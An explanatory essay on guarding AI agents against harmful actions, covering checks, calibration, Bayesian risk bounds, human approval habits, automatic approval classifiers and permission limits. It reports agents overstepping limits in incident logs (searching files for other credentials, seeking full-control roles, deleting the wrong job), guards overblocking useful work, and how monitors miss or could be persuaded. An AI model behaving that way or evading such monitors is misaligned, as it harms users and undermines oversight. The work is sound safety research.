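In WASP, the harm comes from planted instructions, which a guard can often reject without predicting their consequences. In HarnessAudit, the forbidden records look like plausible places to find what the user wants. The two benchmarks also use different scores. Compliance counts whole tasks, while safety adherence is a graded score that falls with each violation, so a 43-point rise in compliance can't be compared directly with an 8-point rise in safety adherence.

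SafePred's test agent was weak, so a second model's suggestions could easily help it. The agents that Zhao and colleagues tested on digital work already had completion scores above 83, so suggestions could raise their scores less and interruptions could lower them more.

JANUS, SafeMCP and SeerGuard all train their predictors to recognise risk. In their online experiments, Zhao and colleagues used general-purpose models without this training as predictors. Their results are therefore a fair challenge to guards that rely on prompting, but they don't test trained guards. Training can't explain why these results differ from SafePred's main results, because those also came from a predictor without this training.

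A language model judged SafePred's compliance on both of its benchmarks. HarnessAudit bases its safety score on records of tool calls, file access and messages, and *IS-Bench* checks the state of the simulated house. A language-model judge may give a guard higher scores if both tend to classify the same actions as safe. No study here has tested this.

Developers choose which rival guards to compare with their own and how to set them up. Zhao and colleagues had no guard of their own to promote, but they tested a general version of SafePred's design rather than the system that Chen and colleagues tuned. That system includes a replanning step, which may help agents finish their tasks.

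The choice of benchmark probably matters a lot. In *DreamGuard*'s tests, SafePred also made an agent safer but much less useful, and Zhao and colleagues found a similar but smaller trade-off.

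## What should an agent do when its predictions may be wrong?

An agent can test many of its beliefs with far less trouble than acting on a false one would cause. For example, the mailbox agent can search the archive for a copy of the lease before it deletes everything older than five years. A mistake in a read-only check like this does no damage by itself.

### What a check is worth

The rule for building a copy, p × L × d > c, also applies to a check. Here p is the chance of a loss, L its size, d the chance that the check reveals the problem in time, and c the cost of the check. The rule comes from comparing two expected costs:

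expected cost without the check = p × L

expected cost with the check = p × L × (1 − d) + c

If a permanent deletion has a 0.1% chance of destroying something worth $20,000, and searching first would reveal the problem 80% of the time, the search is worth up to $16.

This estimate assumes that the agent can drop a harmful plan for free and that the search never raises a false alarm. Relaxing these assumptions changes the estimate little. If each abandoned deletion costs $10 in lost time and the search wrongly reports a problem in 5% of harmless cases, the search is still worth about $15.50.

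A bigger difficulty is that the agent estimates p from the same beliefs that the search should test. An agent that is sure the archive has a copy might put p at 0.001%, which would make the search worth only 16 cents. But if a search costs one cent, it is worth running unless p is below about 1 in 1.6 million. So when the possible loss is large, an agent should run cheap checks however confident it is.

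Some guards already check facts from the system itself instead of relying on the agent's account of it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier, a language model that approves or blocks the coding agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier receives a list of the project's unsaved changes before the agent runs a command that could discard them. It also checks whether the destination is public before the agent uploads code.

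More information of this kind seems to help. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the environment, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had already seen some of these attacks, but Apollo kept one set secret, and the classifier caught about half of the attacks in that set that it had previously missed.

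### Finding the assumption that matters most

An agent can decide what to check by identifying what would have to be true for the action to be harmless. These conditions usually concern which object the action will affect, how far the effect will spread, whether earlier steps worked, and what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's log in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The agent assumed that this job belonged to the user, which it could probably have checked by looking up the owner.

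Suppose the mailbox agent is about to delete 4,000 old messages permanently. The table lists four of its assumptions, with invented figures.

| Assumption | Chance it is false | Loss if false | Read-only check | Chance of detection | Check is worth up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The archive has a copy of every signed document | 0.1% | $20,000 | Look for each signed document in the archive | 80% | $16.00 |
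| All the selected messages are over five years old | 1% | $500 | List the newest ones | 95% | $4.75 |
| No current work depends on them | 2% | $300 | Search recent mail for replies to them | 50% | $3.00 |
| The user wanted letters deleted as well as newsletters | 3% | $400 | None | 0% | $0.00 |

The assumption least likely to be false is the most worth checking, because the loss would be so large if it were false. The agent can't settle the last assumption by searching, but it might by asking the user. If the answer would reveal an existing misunderstanding 90% of the time, asking would be worth up to $10.80.

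Like written rules, the list covers only what somebody thinks of, so it would probably miss that the newsletter also serves as a payment reminder. A standard question, such as "Does anything else depend on this object?", might prompt the agent to look.

### When to trust a probability

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Of all the actions it rates at a 1% risk, about one in 100 should cause harm. Confirming this for rare accidents takes a lot of data. If n similar actions cause no harm, we can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 3/n. An agent would therefore need about 3,000 harmless deletions in a row to show, with that confidence, that the risk of a deletion causing harm is below about 0.1%.

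A calibrated predictor can also be useless. If 1% of all deletions cause harm, a predictor that gives every deletion a 1% chance of harm is perfectly calibrated, but it rates deleting the lease as no riskier than deleting a newsletter.

An agent can ask the user when its confidence is low. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a language model that sorts tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. When a user's rule banned one kind of consequence, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring low-confidence cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Most of the misses remained, because the model was confident in its wrong answers.

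Disagreement between predictors is another warning sign, because if they give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. Yan had the model classify ten difficult tools and ten clear ones, ten times each. Its labels for what the tools do varied between runs for five of the difficult tools and none of the clear ones.

Agreement among predictors is less informative because they can share errors. Suppose three predictors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same action only 0.1% of the time. But if the same false note misleads all three about 5% of harmful actions, they will all miss at least that 5%. Models trained on similar text can also make the same mistake because they lack the same facts, as the two terminal models did with the new command option.

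Giving a checker different information than the agent has can help. Anthropic hides the agent's own messages and the tools' replies from the classifier that checks the agent's actions, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. When Anthropic included this material, the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorised. But without it, if the agent names a job to cancel, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

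### Acting on the most worrying plausible theory

A guard can act on the most worrying prediction that the evidence still supports, rather than averaging several predictions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out when this gives a reliable upper bound on the risk.

They imagine a committee whose members have different theories about the world, all equally consistent with the evidence, and one of whom is right. A majority vote fails if the correct member is outvoted. But the highest risk that any member predicts can't be lower than the correct member's prediction, so it is a safe upper bound. In practice some theories fit the evidence better than others, so Bengio and colleagues weight them using Bayes' rule:

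weight after the evidence ∝ weight before × probability of the evidence under the theory

The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a guard gives 95% weight to the theory that the archive copies everything, which makes the risk of deletion 0.1%, and 5% to the theory that the archive skips attachments, which makes it 60%. The weighted average is about 3.1%, so a guard with a 5% limit would allow the deletion. A cautious guard would use the 60% and block it.

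Bengio and colleagues first consider independent observations from a source that doesn't change. The guard multiplies each theory's weight by the risk it predicts and picks the theory with the largest result, which in this example is the theory that the archive skips attachments. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, the risk predicted by the chosen theory is at least as high as the true risk. The proof doesn't give a general figure for how many observations are enough.

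An agent's observations aren't independent, because each action affects what it sees next. For this case, the guard ranks the theories by weight. It keeps each theory whose weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is then:

true risk ≤ highest risk under any theory the guard keeps

This holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α < δ × w, where w is the true theory's weight before any evidence. Misleading evidence can lower the true theory's weight, but the chance that it ever falls below δ × w is at most δ. If it doesn't fall below that level, it stays above α, so the guard keeps the true theory.

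The guarantee can require extreme caution. If the true theory starts with a weight of 1% and the designer wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%. The guard then has to keep every theory with a weight of at least 0.05%, and any one of them can block the action.

Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simple game with ten options, where a reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the game. With a small α, the guard rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but left the agent with little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the cautious bound had no clear practical advantage over the weighted average, because the two guards performed similarly and each was sometimes better.

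The guarantee also holds only if the guard's theories include the true one. In Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluation, a guard that still gave enough weight to the internet being real would have blocked the program that Claude Mythos 5 published. But the bound would offer no protection if none of the guard's theories included the possibility that a newsletter might be a payment reminder.

Applying the method to an office would also take an enormous amount of computation. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the weights, but acknowledge that the networks' errors could be dangerous and that an agent might learn to exploit them. They do not resolve how to limit overcaution or how to turn safety rules in ordinary language into probabilities. They also suggest replacing complete theories with partial accounts of what could go wrong. A language model could do something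 similar by listing several explanations that fit the evidence and judging the action under each, though without the mathematical guarantee.

### What a useful question contains

A user can resolve doubts that no search can, but only if the agent explains the possible consequences when it asks. Of the 290 reports of file accidents that Zhong and colleagues studied, 31 involved approval requests that showed a command but not its effects on files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it allows whatever the script contains.

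The mailbox agent could make a better request by explaining that it is about to permanently delete 4,000 messages, that 37 of them contain signed documents, and that it has found copies of every document except the lease. The user could then see the consequence, whether it can be undone, and what the agent is unsure about, and could answer in a few seconds.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend making the consequences and reversibility of actions clearer, and letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. Otherwise, an agent that is refused permission to delete the lease with one command might try another.

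### How often people approve without reading

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the agent's plans. A careful user would approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the requests.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During a coding session, Anthropic replaced one of the usual requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. But Anthropic had a product to promote, and the testers may have been less careful than real users because they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose.

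Practitioners' own accounts suggest that carelessness is less common, but still widespread. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the code an agent wrote, the figure was still 61%. Approval without close review was more common among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). This difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters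 because heavy users may both hear of more problems and receive more requests.

People can do much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the ones that went too far. However, the 18 requests were in plain language and more than a third went too far, whereas in ordinary work a person might see one dangerous request among hundreds of technical ones.

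Letting people set rules in advance didn't help. One group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They blocked only 97 of 245 unauthorised actions (39.6%) and had approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, everyone in this group who was asked whether the agent could call the airport to confirm a flight said yes, although the call wasn't part of the task.

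### Automatic approval

Many users have stopped supervising individual actions, so for them the alternative to an imperfect automatic check is no check. Zhong and colleagues link 80 of their 290 reports to users who approved everything automatically, and Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

Claude Code's auto mode lets tools that can't change anything run freely. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because users can review them in the version history. Most other actions go to a classifier with two stages. The first stage quickly decides whether to allow or flag an action, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about it before making the final decision.

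On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A better forecast wouldn't prevent such misses, because the classifier had already identified what the action would do.

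In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers rejected only six of the 116 it missed, so having them review every action as well would have added very little. A person who reviewed only a few important actions might do better.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference could partly reflect the kind of work they were doing. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

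OpenAI has taken a similar approach with its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews actions that would reach outside Codex's sandbox. With this system, Codex stops for a person's approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval. The reviewing agent approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

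### Does caution make agents useless?

Some guards stop a lot of useful work, as SeerGuard did with two of the phone agents. The damage depends on both the number of false alarms and what happens after each one. SeerGuard ends the task, whereas Claude Code's agent receives the reason for the block and can try another way. According to Anthropic, the agent then usually has to make one extra attempt after a false alarm.

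If an agent could retry without limit, a bad plan would have many chances to get past the classifier. Claude Code therefore hands control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI's documentation describes a similar limit for Codex, which stops after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. If the user overrules a denial, the permission covers only one attempt at that exact action.

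An agent can also match its response to the kind of doubt.

| Situation | Response | Mailbox example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can undo the action exactly, and it fits the task | Proceed | Move a newsletter to the trash |
| The harm depends on something the agent can look up | Check | Look for copies of signed documents before deleting |
| The harm depends on the user's wishes or an outsider's response | Ask | Forward a staff complaint |
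| The action breaks a fixed rule, or a serious doubt remains | Refuse | Permanently delete the only copy of the lease |

This costs much less than asking every time. If answering a question takes $2 worth of a person's time, asking about all 4,000 messages would cost $8,000. Spending $1 on searches and asking only about the lease would cost $3 in total. The user would also be more likely to read a single question than the last of several thousand.

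### Limits that don't depend on prediction

All four responses can fail if the agent is wrong about its situation. A limit on permissions doesn't have this weakness, because the system blocks a forbidden action whatever the agent believes. If the token that PocketOS's agent found had allowed changes only to web addresses, the same false belief would have led to an error message.

Permission limits reduce the possible loss from a mistake. If the mailbox agent can move messages to the trash but can't delete them permanently, a mistake might cost $50 in recovery time instead of $20,000. Even if the chance of a mistake were 10% instead of the predicted 0.1%, the expected loss would be only $5. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommends isolated environments partly for this reason, and warns that the classifier may allow a risky action if it lacks information about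 the user's systems.

Withholding a permission from an agent is a stronger safeguard than relying on a language model to enforce a rule. Auto mode's classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, but it still has to recognise them. A mail server that rejects every request for permanent deletion doesn't have to judge what the agent is trying to do.

Users seem to accept such limits readily. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 81.3% were more willing to grant access with clear boundaries. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, more than half of the responses were that agents should be bounded, observable or reversible.

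An agent may find a way around limits on its actions. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent that couldn't log in to a system began searching files for other credentials. In another case, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the account. The limits therefore have to cover every credential the agent can reach and its ability to grant new access.

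Some harmful actions use permissions that the agent needs for its job. The mailbox agent has to forward messages, so it can also forward the staff complaint to the contractor. The office could restrict forwarding to its own addresses, but the agent would then have to ask a person whenever the contractor needed a message.
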